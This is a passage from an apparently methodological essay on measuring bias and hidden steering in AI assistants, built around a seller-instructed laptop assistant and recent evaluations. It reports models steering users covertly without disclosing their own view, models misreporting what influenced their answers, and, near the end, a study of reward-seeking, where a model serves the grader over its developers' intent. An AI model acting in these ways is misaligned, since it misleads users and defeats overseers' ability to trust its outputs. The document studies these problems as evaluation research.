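| Uniform neutrality | About the same answer whatever metadata accompany the question | User control |
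| Reflective neutrality | A system that shares the user's leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | A description of the whole system's bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems that answer differently | Safety, clarity |

If there is no neutral point, it is hard to say what these techniques approximate. They make more sense as eight separate standards, each of which would give an auditor a different reference. Uniform neutrality falls short on only one criterion, but because it tests whether the answer depends on who is asking, a model that urged every user to vote for the same party would pass perfectly.

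### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. A grading model scores each reply from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason.

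OpenAI also created reference replies to illustrate its own rules on objectivity, and used them to develop the scoring instructions and check the grader. Even these replies score above zero, so a model's score should be compared with theirs. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and about 30% less bias for the later GPT-5 models. If the reference replies scored 0.04, for example, GPT-4o's score would exceed theirs by 0.067. The scale does not measure the direction of political bias, so two models that lean opposite ways could receive the same score.

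In a separate sample of real use, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The total includes replies about recipes and computer code, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. The rate measures how often users encounter bias, so a model could have a low rate and still lean heavily whenever politics came up.

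Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses two replies as references for each other instead of comparing them with an ideal reply. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and the requests in each pair approach the same topic from opposite political sides. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Separate scores record how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

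These scores are not directly comparable, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it ran its own models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives results with and without the system prompt. The prompt tells the model to be even-handed, so the difference between the two results shows how much that instruction contributes. Without the prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and its predecessor Mythos 5 scored 94.9%. The gain came mainly from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

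Treating two sides alike does not guarantee accurate answers or neutral advice. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company aims for political answers that are both accurate and balanced, but where the evidence favours one side, equally strong replies may be less accurate. A model can also argue both sides equally well when asked and still favour one when giving advice, as Pradhan and colleagues found in some of the models they tested. For example, the laptop assistant might write equally good cases for A and B, then recommend A to 68 shoppers out of 100.

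The evaluator also has to decide which two requests are opposites. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The difference could come from the models, or the liberal questions might be more provocative. The neutral wording is also a choice, so the evaluator now has to define a midpoint for the questions instead of the replies. In one of OpenAI's examples, the charged versions concern women's rights and hostility to having children, while the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?"

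The standards also differ on whether replies without a substantive answer are neutral. Fisher and colleagues treat refusal as a way to approximate neutrality, whereas OpenAI counts it as bias unless the model has a valid reason to refuse. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar disagreement between two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, which was greatest for Llama 4's replies. When a reply only said that an issue is complex and that people differ, GPT-5 sometimes rated the pair of replies as even-handed, while Claude marked it down for not engaging with the request.

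### Legal tests

European law has its own counterfactuals. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, prohibits traders from misleading or pressuring consumers in ways likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have taken. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has a similar test for AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if several conditions hold together:

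- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The natural reference for "otherwise" is the same situation without the practice in question. If the practice is the seller's instruction, the reference is the unmodified assistant, and the relevant shift is the one that came to +18, but measured in purchases. The shoppers' earlier choice would be a poor substitute, since many might have changed their minds after an honest comparison. The buying guide is useful mainly as evidence of what an informed shopper would choose.

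A large shift alone satisfies neither test. An open, accurate argument for A may change many purchases without impairing anyone's ability to decide. The AI Act also requires significant harm, and buying a slightly worse laptop would rarely qualify. Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, common and legitimate advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The law therefore treats ordinary advertising as part of the neutral background, much as the inaction baseline does.

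### Is a declared baseline enough?

Even if no baseline is neutral, a measured shift reflects more than the auditor's preferences. The seller's instruction adds 18 points whatever anyone thinks a neutral assistant would recommend, just as the difference in height between two hills is the same wherever surveyors set sea level.

A declared baseline is therefore enough to support a claim about what the instruction did. It doesn't justify calling the assistant biased or neutral, because that would treat zero difference from the baseline as neutral. The shop could declare the buying guide its baseline and truthfully report that its assistant under-recommends A by 7 points.

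Trying several references shows how much such a claim depends on which one is chosen. Reporting where the sign changes is more informative than averaging the four shifts, which would give +11.75. The assistant favours A relative to any reference below 68%, so someone who denies that it favours A has to defend a reference that recommends A to at least 68 of these shoppers. The buying guide may be such a reference. The disagreement is then about whether A suits that many people, a question about laptops that evidence can help to answer.

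This method is only as good as its list of references. Two models trained on the same product reviews may share a bias, as may a guide whose writers read those reviews, so agreement among them would be weak evidence of neutrality. Political tests have the same weakness. Anthropic's paired requests mainly concern current American politics, and a model could treat both American parties alike while assuming something that people in other countries dispute.

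The auditor should also choose the references before seeing any results, since someone who chose afterwards could report whichever result suited them, from −7 to +28. Usually the decision being made determines which reference comes first. A shop deciding whether to drop the instruction needs the comparison with the unmodified assistant, while a shopper deciding whether to trust the recommendation would learn more from the comparison with the buying guide.

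## Scoring the direction of a reply

An auditor can count recommendations only if every reply recommends either laptop A or laptop B. Many replies don't clearly pick one. For example, a reply might praise A's screen, warn about its battery and suggest waiting for a sale. To give such a reply a direction, researchers write two opposing answers, called endpoints, and have a judge place the reply on a numbered scale between them. The signed shift is the average score in the observed condition minus the average score in the reference condition.

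The wording of the endpoints determines which replies get similar scores. On a scale from "buy B" to "buy A", advice to wait falls in the middle. On a scale from "do not buy A" to "buy A", the same advice falls near "do not buy A", as does praise of B. An auditor who wants to know whether the shop favours A over B should therefore use the first scale.

### Endpoints, judges and scales

Pradhan and colleagues scored replies this way on 220 questions with no agreed answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI systems. For each question they prepared two one-sentence answers of similar length and tone. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored every reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers averaged the two scores. A score of −4 means unequivocal support for one answer, +4 unequivocal support for the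 other, and 0 no net support for either.

The judges are instructed to ignore eloquence and accuracy, not to treat explaining a view as endorsing it, and to count a caveat only if it changes the net support. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.98, but the judges may share mistakes, and the researchers had no human ratings to check the scores against.

Each judge saw the two endpoints in random order, because order can affect a model's answer. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used models in place of survey respondents to choose between pairs of policy proposals. Reversing the order of the proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices. Randomising the order stops this bias from always favouring the same endpoint, though it doesn't correct individual scores.

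The judge also shouldn't know which condition produced a reply, since a judge who knows that the seller favours A may find favouritism in an ordinary sentence. Pradhan and colleagues write in their main text that the judges saw the original prompt, but the judge template they print contains only the question, the endpoints and the reply. Without the prompt, a judge can't tell which direction a reply leans if it merely says "I agree with your view", so the researchers left such replies out.

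Hiding the prompt from the judge may not be enough, because the reply can reveal it. One of Qwen's replies begins "Your inclination to use Kubernetes", which shows the judge that the user favored Kubernetes. Style can also reveal the condition. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues removed the prompts from 27 conversations held under three different policies. A classifier given only the assistant's remaining text still identified the policy 55.6% of the time, versus 33.3% for guessing. An auditor can run the same check before trusting a blinded score.

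The choice of numerical scale also affects scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same replies on thirteen numerical scales and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. Replacing a scale of 0 to 5 with one of −5 to 5 changed the average score on each of six benchmarks by less than two points, but the scores of 5% to 21% of individual replies, depending on the benchmark, changed by more than ten points.

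Judges can also misread the zero on a centred scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared model judges with human raters. Judges using a scale of −3 to 3 overrated the toxicity of sentences by 0.31 points on average, after conversion to a seven-point scale. They probably took zero to mean "neutral", when it stood for a sentence halfway between harmless and extremely toxic. Longer prompts that explained each value reduced the error. A centred scale suits support for A or B better than toxicity, because support has a neutral middle. A constant error also cancels out when the auditor subtracts one condition's score from the other's, if both use the same scale and judge.

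*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes two alternatives to using the judge's most likely score for each reply. The judge can compare two texts and pick the one further along the scale, or the researcher can average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it.

Some questions do not need a stance judge because the answer is a number. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble is to pop, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. A language model only has to extract the figures, and comparing them shows the direction. If the two probabilities had been equal, the researchers could not have told whether the model had no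 preference or had one that did not affect its answer.

### Own influence and ask influence

A reply that supports A may reflect the model's own leaning or the shopper's. To separate them, Pradhan and colleagues put each question to six models in four ways, always in a new conversation:

- *Forced choice*: the model must pick one endpoint. Six samples establish the model's own side.
- *Advocacy*: the user asks for the strongest argument for one endpoint.
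- *Hypothetical*: the user reports having been asked the question, leans towards one endpoint and wants help thinking it through.
- *Advice*: the user faces the decision in person and leans towards one endpoint. For example, the user's plane has just landed and the user is deciding whether to stand up.

In the last three framings, each model replied three times for each endpoint. The researchers flipped signs where necessary so that a positive score always means support for the side the model picked. They dropped 13 of the 1,320 combinations of model and question because the forced choices split evenly.

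Each question now has a pair of scores. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and s₂ the score when the user leans away from it. In the advocacy framing, the side the user wants argued takes the place of the lean. Own influence m and ask influence d are

m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2.

Suppose a model's reply scores +3 when the user leans towards the model's side and −1 when the user leans away from it. The average score is m = (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the replies tilt one point towards the model's side on average. Half the difference between the scores is d = (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the user's lean moves the score two points up or down from that average.

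Because scores stop at ±4, the sizes of m and d can't add up to more than 4. A model with d = 4 and m = 0 follows the user completely, which Pradhan and colleagues call compliance. A model with m = 4 and d = 0 argues for its own pick with every user, which they call conviction. A negative d means the model argues against whatever the user leans towards, and a negative m means it argues against its own pick.

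In one real pair, GPT-5.6 Terra's replies opposed passengers crowding the aisle as soon as the plane lands. The reply scored +3.5 for a user who agreed with that position and +4 for a user who disagreed, so m = 3.75 and d = −0.25. This is nearly pure conviction, but the position also seems like good advice, since the seatbelt sign is usually still on.

Ask influence compares the replies to two users who lean opposite ways, whereas own influence takes the zero point of the scale, "no net support", as its neutral baseline. A model with good reasons for its side will therefore have a high m, just as an assistant that recommends the better laptop can show a large shift towards it.

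### What the six models did

The models complied almost completely in the advocacy framing, which resembles the laboratories' paired-request tests. Across all models and questions, d was 3.87 and m was close to zero.

The models behaved very differently when the user wanted help thinking a question through. These are the averages for the public-policy questions in the hypothetical framing:

| Model | Own influence m | Ask influence d | Replies with no verdict |
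|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported the side the user leaned towards, while Sonnet and Muse usually reached no verdict. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user. That fits some individual questions, such as student debt, where all six of its replies began with "No", but it seems too strong for the average. Adding and subtracting the two figures gives +2.93 for users who share Grok's side and +0.11 for users who don't. Only 3% of Grok's replies lacked a verdict, so with users who didn't share its side, its verdicts for its own side and for theirs must have roughly cancelled out.

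The models pushed toward their own side most on moral questions and least on policy questions. When the decision became the user's own, d fell by about half a point on average and m stayed about the same.

A separate pair of classifiers tested replies for one-sided criticism. In the hypothetical framing, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side and 16% when the user leaned towards it. Of the critical replies, 85% did not disclose that the model had its own view.

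Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, but the 85% includes both replies that state a verdict and replies that list considerations favouring one side without stating one. Disclosure means presenting a view as the model's own. Grok did this in only 1% of its critical replies, yet it gave a verdict in nearly every reply. A user who reads "No, governments should not cancel student debt" can see which side the reply takes, but the slant in a list of considerations is harder to spot. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, so models can disclose a view while disagreeing.

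The researchers also looked for the model's side inside the three open-weight models, using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. On policy questions, the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies mostly followed the user. Editing the hidden states against the model's side moved Qwen's average score in the hypothetical framing from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's advice also reversed, although about half of its replies were garbled at full strength, and Muse's advice barely changed. Random edits of the same size had little effect. The targeted edit left advocacy almost unchanged, which suggests that these models use the information about their own side when giving advice but not when arguing on request.

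### A forced choice can create a position

Re-signing requires every model to have a side, and a forced choice supplies one even if the model barely favours it. On the policy questions, Muse took a strong position 73% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 took one 4% of the time. The two models have similar values of m and d, but Muse usually had a strong view that it didn't express, while Sonnet rarely had one. For Sonnet, m measures the tilt towards a side it might not have chosen under slightly different wording.

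In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead. Models gave one of these two answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Leaving those comparisons out made the remaining preferences better predictors of what the models chose in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between preferences and choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

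This is a good argument for allowing "depends" when establishing which side a model takes, and analysing only the questions on which it still picks a side. The auditor then learns about fewer questions, probably those on which the model is under the least pressure to hedge. Allowing neutral answers everywhere can leave too little to analyse. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed them in the dilemmas too, many of the correlations fell to around zero or below. Researchers also disagree about which way forced choice distorts the results. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' choices looked close to random after correction for the order and labels of the options, and another in which cultural leanings became stronger without fixed options.

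### Different replies that score zero

A score of zero can come from a reply that argues both sides well, one that avoids the question, or one that says almost nothing. Survey researchers face a similar ambiguity when respondents choose the middle of a scale. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, asked such respondents whether they held a middle opinion or had none, and the vast majority had none. The questions concerned subjects that few people follow closely, such as nanotechnology, so the proportion may be lower for familiar ones. Even so, a judge that gives a chatbot's reply a zero should also record why.

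Another remedy is to score support for each side separately. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, tested several ways of combining such ratings, including one that the psychologist Kaplan proposed in 1972. The difference between the two ratings gives the direction, and the weaker of the two indicates ambivalence. Riketta had 100 students rate their positive and negative feelings about an imaginary person, and the difference had a correlation of 0.82 with how much they liked that person. For the laptops, with support scored from 0 to 4, the method would separate replies that a single scale treats as the same:

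| Reply | Support for A | Support for B | Difference | Weaker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a strong case for each laptop | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Declines to compare them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends A but mentions a strength of B | 3 | 1 | +2 | 1 |

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) separated neutrality from refusal by giving the judge four verdicts: agree, disagree, neutral and refusal. A simulated user discussed 38 topics with each of 13 assistants in five-turn conversations. The median assistant mirrored the user's side on 50% of topics in conversations where the user asked for its opinion, and on 79% in those where the user argued without asking for it. A model's apparent position therefore depends heavily on how the user behaves, but Pradhan and colleagues used single replies to one prompt template per framing.

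Nogueira and colleagues also included a user with no lean, which the m and d method lacks. In the example with scores of +3 and −1, m = 1 is the midpoint between the scores for two users who each lean. A reply to an undecided user might score +1, but it might also score +3 if the model gives its own view until somebody objects. An auditor who cares about undecided shoppers should score replies to them directly.

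### Omissions and changes of subject

A score between two endpoints cannot reflect what a reply leaves out. If the assistant discusses A and B fairly but never mentions that the shopper could repair the old laptop, the reply scores zero. It may also score zero if it shifts the conversation from whether to buy a laptop to how to pay for one.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models leave religion out of their replies to 150 questions about topics such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. A reply passes if it merely names a faith, a practice such as prayer, or a figure such as a rabbi or imam. Any reply leaves out most of what it could say, so the researchers needed a standard for which omissions matter. They asked 1,125 people in the United States whether they expected a religious element in the answers. All 27 models fell short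 of those expectations, and they mentioned religion more often in answers about death or the meaning of life than in answers about addiction or family conflict. The researchers chose the 150 questions from a pool of 343 because the gap between expectations and replies was largest for those questions, so the results overstate the gap for such questions in general.

An auditor can measure an instruction's effect on omissions without a survey. If 30% of the assistant's replies mention repair without the seller's instruction and 5% do with it, the instruction has reduced mentions of repair by 25 percentage points. The auditor needs a survey of shoppers, or some other standard, only to claim that replies *should* mention repair. As with any other outcome, the auditor should list the options to look for before seeing the results.

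### Movement towards a goal and away from it

With more than one scale, a shift can be partly towards the target and partly in another direction. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separated these parts for requests to rewrite a text. They treated each text as a point whose coordinates are its reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They calculated all four using fixed rules, without a judge, and rescaled each to run from 0 to 1.

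Let z₀ be the original text, z* the point the user asked for, and ẑ the text the model produced. The total error is the distance between z* and ẑ. The part parallel to the requested movement, from z₀ to z*, comes from changing the requested feature too much or too little. The orthogonal part comes from changes the user didn't ask for.

Take an invented case with two dimensions, reading difficulty and formality. The original text is at (0.3, 0.3). The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.7, 0.3), and the model produces a text at (0.6, 0.6). Reading difficulty is 0.1 short of the goal, which is the parallel part. Formality is 0.3 too high, which is the orthogonal part. Chang and colleagues divide the parallel part by the distance the user requested, 0.4, and the orthogonal part by the distance the text actually moved, which is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42:

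parallel error = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

orthogonal error = 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71.

The model came fairly close to the requested difficulty, but its overall change was 45 degrees away from the requested direction. The experiments found roughly similar behavior. Llama 3.3 70B had a median orthogonal error of 0.718, the best in its family. When users asked it for harder text without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal too.

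A model that changes nothing has no side effects, so a low orthogonal error is not enough on its own. In a simpler version of the task, Llama 3.1 8B copied the original text in 13.2% of cases. Copying shows up in the parallel error, because the text moves none of the requested distance.

An auditor can use the same split for steering by replacing the user's request with the suspected target. For the laptop assistant, one axis could be support for A and the other the price of the laptop it recommends. The auditor finds the average position of the replies with and without the seller's instruction, then splits the movement between the two averages into a part towards A and a part in price. The auditor should keep the sign of the part towards A, which the error measures above discard because they treat overshooting and undershooting alike. A rise in price doesn't prove that the seller had a second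 aim. If A is the more expensive laptop, recommending it more often also raises the average price, much as harder text tends to be more formal.

The result also depends on which features the auditor measures and in what units. If the auditor counts price in hundreds of dollars instead of single dollars, the price movement becomes a hundred times smaller and the overall shift appears to point more directly at A. Chang and colleagues avoid arbitrary units by scaling each feature so that the middle 95% of their source texts runs from 0 to 1, and an auditor could do the same with replies from the reference condition. Rescaling can't account for a feature the auditor didn't measure, such as whether the reply mentions the return policy.

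## Running the system against a different model, prompt or objective

Once the auditor has settled on an outcome and a scale for it, they can compare the assistant with a reference system. The reference may use a different model, a different prompt, or the same prompt with a different product to favour. The auditor must also decide which conversation the two systems respond to.

### One shared history or two conversations

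The auditor can give both systems the same recorded history and sample only the next reply from each. This measures the local difference, or how differently the two systems respond at that point. The auditor can instead have each system hold its own conversation from the first message to the last, which measures the total difference, such as the +18 for the laptops.

A shared history holds constant everything both sides have written so far, and nobody has to play the shopper. But it leaves out whatever the instruction did to the earlier messages. Suppose the seller's instruction also makes the assistant ask more often, early on, whether the shopper travels:

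| | Asks about travel | Recommends A after asking | Recommends A without asking | Recommends A overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 80% | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Without it | 30% | 64% | 44% | 50% |

The local difference is 6 points in histories that contain the travel question and 16 points in the others. If the histories come from the unmodified assistant, the average is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 16 = 13 points. If they come from the assistant with the instruction, the average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 8 points. Both are below 18 points because they omit the effect the instruction has by making the assistant ask the travel question more often. An auditor who reports a local difference should therefore state which system produced the histories.

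Shared histories have another drawback when the two systems use different models. One of them continues a conversation in which another model wrote the assistant's earlier messages, and it may imitate the style and conclusions of those messages. The local difference will then understate how much the two systems would differ if each ran its own conversation.

### A different model

For this comparison, the auditor keeps the user's messages, the system prompt and any tools, and replaces the model. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used GPT-4.1 as the reference and measured how far smaller models diverged from it at each turn:

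D_t = D(q_t ‖ p_t).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q_t is the tested model's distribution over the next token, and p_t is GPT-4.1's. Both models see the same history, so D measures a local difference.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model rewrites a passage as three formal bullet points for eight turns while the user pushes for a chattier style. In the second, the tested models play the customer in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, so the results measure how well a simulated user keeps to its goal, not how an assistant behaves.

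To find out whether divergence keeps growing, they fitted a line to its change from one turn to the next:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b · D_t + noise.

If b is negative, high values of D tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The expected change is zero at D* = −a/b, called the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was about 20.4.

| Model | Equilibrium | Equilibrium with reminders of the goal |
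|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders lower that level. But the reminders raised the fitted level for the 70B model. In τ-bench, they reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% for all three models tested.

The evidence for a pull towards equilibrium is weaker than it looks. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one. The fitted slope, b, would then be about −1, and the line would explain about half of the variation. Without reminders, b was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for the 70B model, and the line explained 49% of the variation for both. For the 8B model with reminders, b was −2.4, a value at which the equation predicts swings that grow every turn. The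 study does show that divergence did not climb steadily over these short conversations.

Comparing GPT-4.1, the reference model, with itself serves as a placebo, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. Its divergence from itself over ten turns is below 0.05 in the text but about 0.7 in the graph cited for this, and the fitted equilibrium is 1.8. A distribution's divergence from itself is zero, so a nonzero figure means the two copies received different inputs or the estimates contain error. Even 1.8 is far below the Llama models' 15 to 20. But reminders reduced average divergence in τ-bench by only 0.4 to 0.8, so if errors there are as large as the higher figures, they could account for the whole reduction.

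The formula also requires both models to assign probabilities to the same tokens. Llama, Qwen and GPT-4.1 have different vocabularies, so a word that is one token for one model may be three for another. Dongre and colleagues do not explain how they matched the vocabularies. If the reference gives zero probability to a token that the tested model might use, the divergence is infinite unless somebody replaces the zero with a small number. If the tested model gives such a token a probability of 0.5, filling in one in ten thousand adds 4.3 nats to the divergence, while filling in one in a billion adds 10.

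The size of the results makes this a concern. A divergence of 15 would be unremarkable as a total for a whole reply, but as an average per token it would mean that the tokens Llama chose were typically about three million times as probable under Llama as under GPT-4.1. That is hard to believe of two models writing similar bullet points.

An auditor can avoid the problem by comparing whole replies, for example by counting how many recommend A. To measure a divergence instead, the auditor can sample complete replies from the tested model and average ln(q/p), where q is the probability of the full text under the tested model and p is its probability under the reference model. This works however each model divides the text, but it requires the reference model's probabilities for text that model did not generate, which many commercial services do not provide.

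Dongre and colleagues also used a judge model, whose scores rose with reminders. But the judge's prompt includes GPT-4.1's reply as the "ideal reference", so these scores depend on the same reference model as the divergence does.

Changing the model also changes many things at once, including training data, knowledge of recent products and style. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT stated a first-person preference for a product in 79% of the replies that recommended any, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. If ChatGPT also favoured some brand more than Gemini did, we could not tell from the comparison whether the cause was a commercial aim, different sources or a greater readiness to choose. A model comparison suits a shop deciding whether to switch models, because the shop would get all the differences together.

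### A different prompt

The auditor got the +18 for the laptops from this kind of comparison, by removing one instruction and keeping everything else the same. Removing an instruction also shortens the prompt, so it can help to run a third version with a harmless instruction of similar length in its place, such as a request to mention the shop's opening hours.

Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a large experiment of this kind by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. They gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share rose from 0% to 100%. The models often switched between treatments that were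 all appropriate, so a reviewer who checked only the quality of the answers could have missed the effect. Only 29.9% of a subset of free-text answers mentioned the advertisement.

These are average effects. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, apply the removal test to a single answer. They give a model a question together with a piece of information that supports a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. They then remove the information, ask the question four more times, and count how many of these answers, c, match the one it supported. The information is:

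- *influential* if the original answer matched it and c is 0 or 1;
- *non-influential* if the original answer did not match it, or c is 3 or 4;
- *unscored* if the original answer matched it and c is 2.

For example, a user suggests that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model agrees. If the model answers Canberra all four times without the suggestion, c is 0 and the suggestion was influential. If the user had suggested Canberra, c would be 4 and the suggestion would be non-influential, even though the model would still have agreed with the user.

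The definition works well for questions that a model nearly always answers the same way, but badly for the laptops, because the unmodified assistant recommends A half the time. If the assistant recommended A in one conversation under the seller's instruction, an auditor who drew four new samples without the instruction would classify that conversation as influential 31% of the time, classify it as non-influential 31% of the time, and leave it unscored the remaining 38%. Because the result depends on chance, the auditor should compare rates over many conversations instead.

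Models are unreliable at reporting what influenced their answers, although asking them would take less computation than running a removal test. Zhou and colleagues had eleven leading models state which information their answers depended on. Nine of them named the user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it was influential. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 named it in 71% and 55% of those cases, but also in 65% and 23% of the cases where it was not. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers, with the statements corrected to match the removal tests, its accuracy rose from 49% to 86%, averaged over influential and non-influential cases. This training still requires removal tests to produce the labels and to check the result.

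### When a removed cause shows no effect

Like the assistant's praise when a checkout banner would have worked anyway, an instruction can seem to have no effect because something else is enough to produce the same result. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Suppose the laptop assistant also reads a review page that praises A, and that either the page or the seller's instruction is enough to raise recommendations of A to 68%:

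| | With the review page | Without the review page |
|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 68% | 68% |
| Without the instruction | 68% | 50% |

If both the instruction and the review page are present, removing either one leaves the rate at 68%. An auditor who tests them one at a time will find that neither has an effect, although together they add 18 points. Zhou and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition, which measures whether the answer depends on a piece of information, not whether the model relied on it internally. This measure is right for a shop that wants to know what deleting the instruction would do today. It could mislead a regulator, because the instruction would start to matter as soon as the review page disappeared.

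The separate effects can also add up to more than the combined effect. Suppose the instruction tells the assistant to recommend the featured laptop, and a label in the catalogue marks A as featured. Neither has any effect without the other, so removing either one lowers the rate by 18 points. The separate effects add up to 36 points, but their combined effect is only 18.

In both cases, the auditor can address the problem by testing combinations of elements. Two suspected elements need four versions of the prompt, as in the table. Ten would need 1,024, so with a long prompt the auditor can include each element at random in half of the runs. The average effect of the instruction in the table would then be 9 points, halfway between its effects with and without the page. The auditor should also report those two effects separately, since neither is 9 points.

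### A different objective

The auditor can swap the laptop names in the instruction instead of removing it, leaving the rest unchanged. If the assistant is following the instruction, its recommendations should switch too. Both versions of the prompt have the same length and tone, and both mention a seller with a favourite, so none of these can explain a difference in the recommendations.

Suppose the assistant recommends A in 68 of 100 conversations when the instruction favours A, and in 38 when it favours B. The rate without any instruction is still 50, so the two versions shift recommendations by +18 and −12 points. Half the difference between these shifts, 15 points, measures how far the recommendations follow the favoured laptop. The average shift is 3 points towards A, which might come from a general effect of sales instructions, such as more recommendations of the expensive laptop,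 or from the assistant following the instruction more readily when it favours A. An auditor who tested only the version favouring A would have attributed all 18 points to the seller's choice of laptop.

In the original version of the flight-booking test that Maier and colleagues repeated, most of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight, which was also the more expensive one. Sponsoring the cheaper flight in half of the runs would separate the effect of sponsorship from any tendency to recommend expensive flights. Salvi and colleagues avoided a similar problem by choosing sponsored books at random.

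In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) swapped a model's beliefs about what other parties want. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model looks the same as one that does what they intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers led the model to believe that the grader and another party had opposite preferences.

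They did not simply state these preferences in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. Instead they wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained the model on them until it treated their contents as true. One copy learned that the grader G prefers a feature f and that the other party D prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

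grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate of f (G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, which was included as a control and should matter little. The main features were coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.

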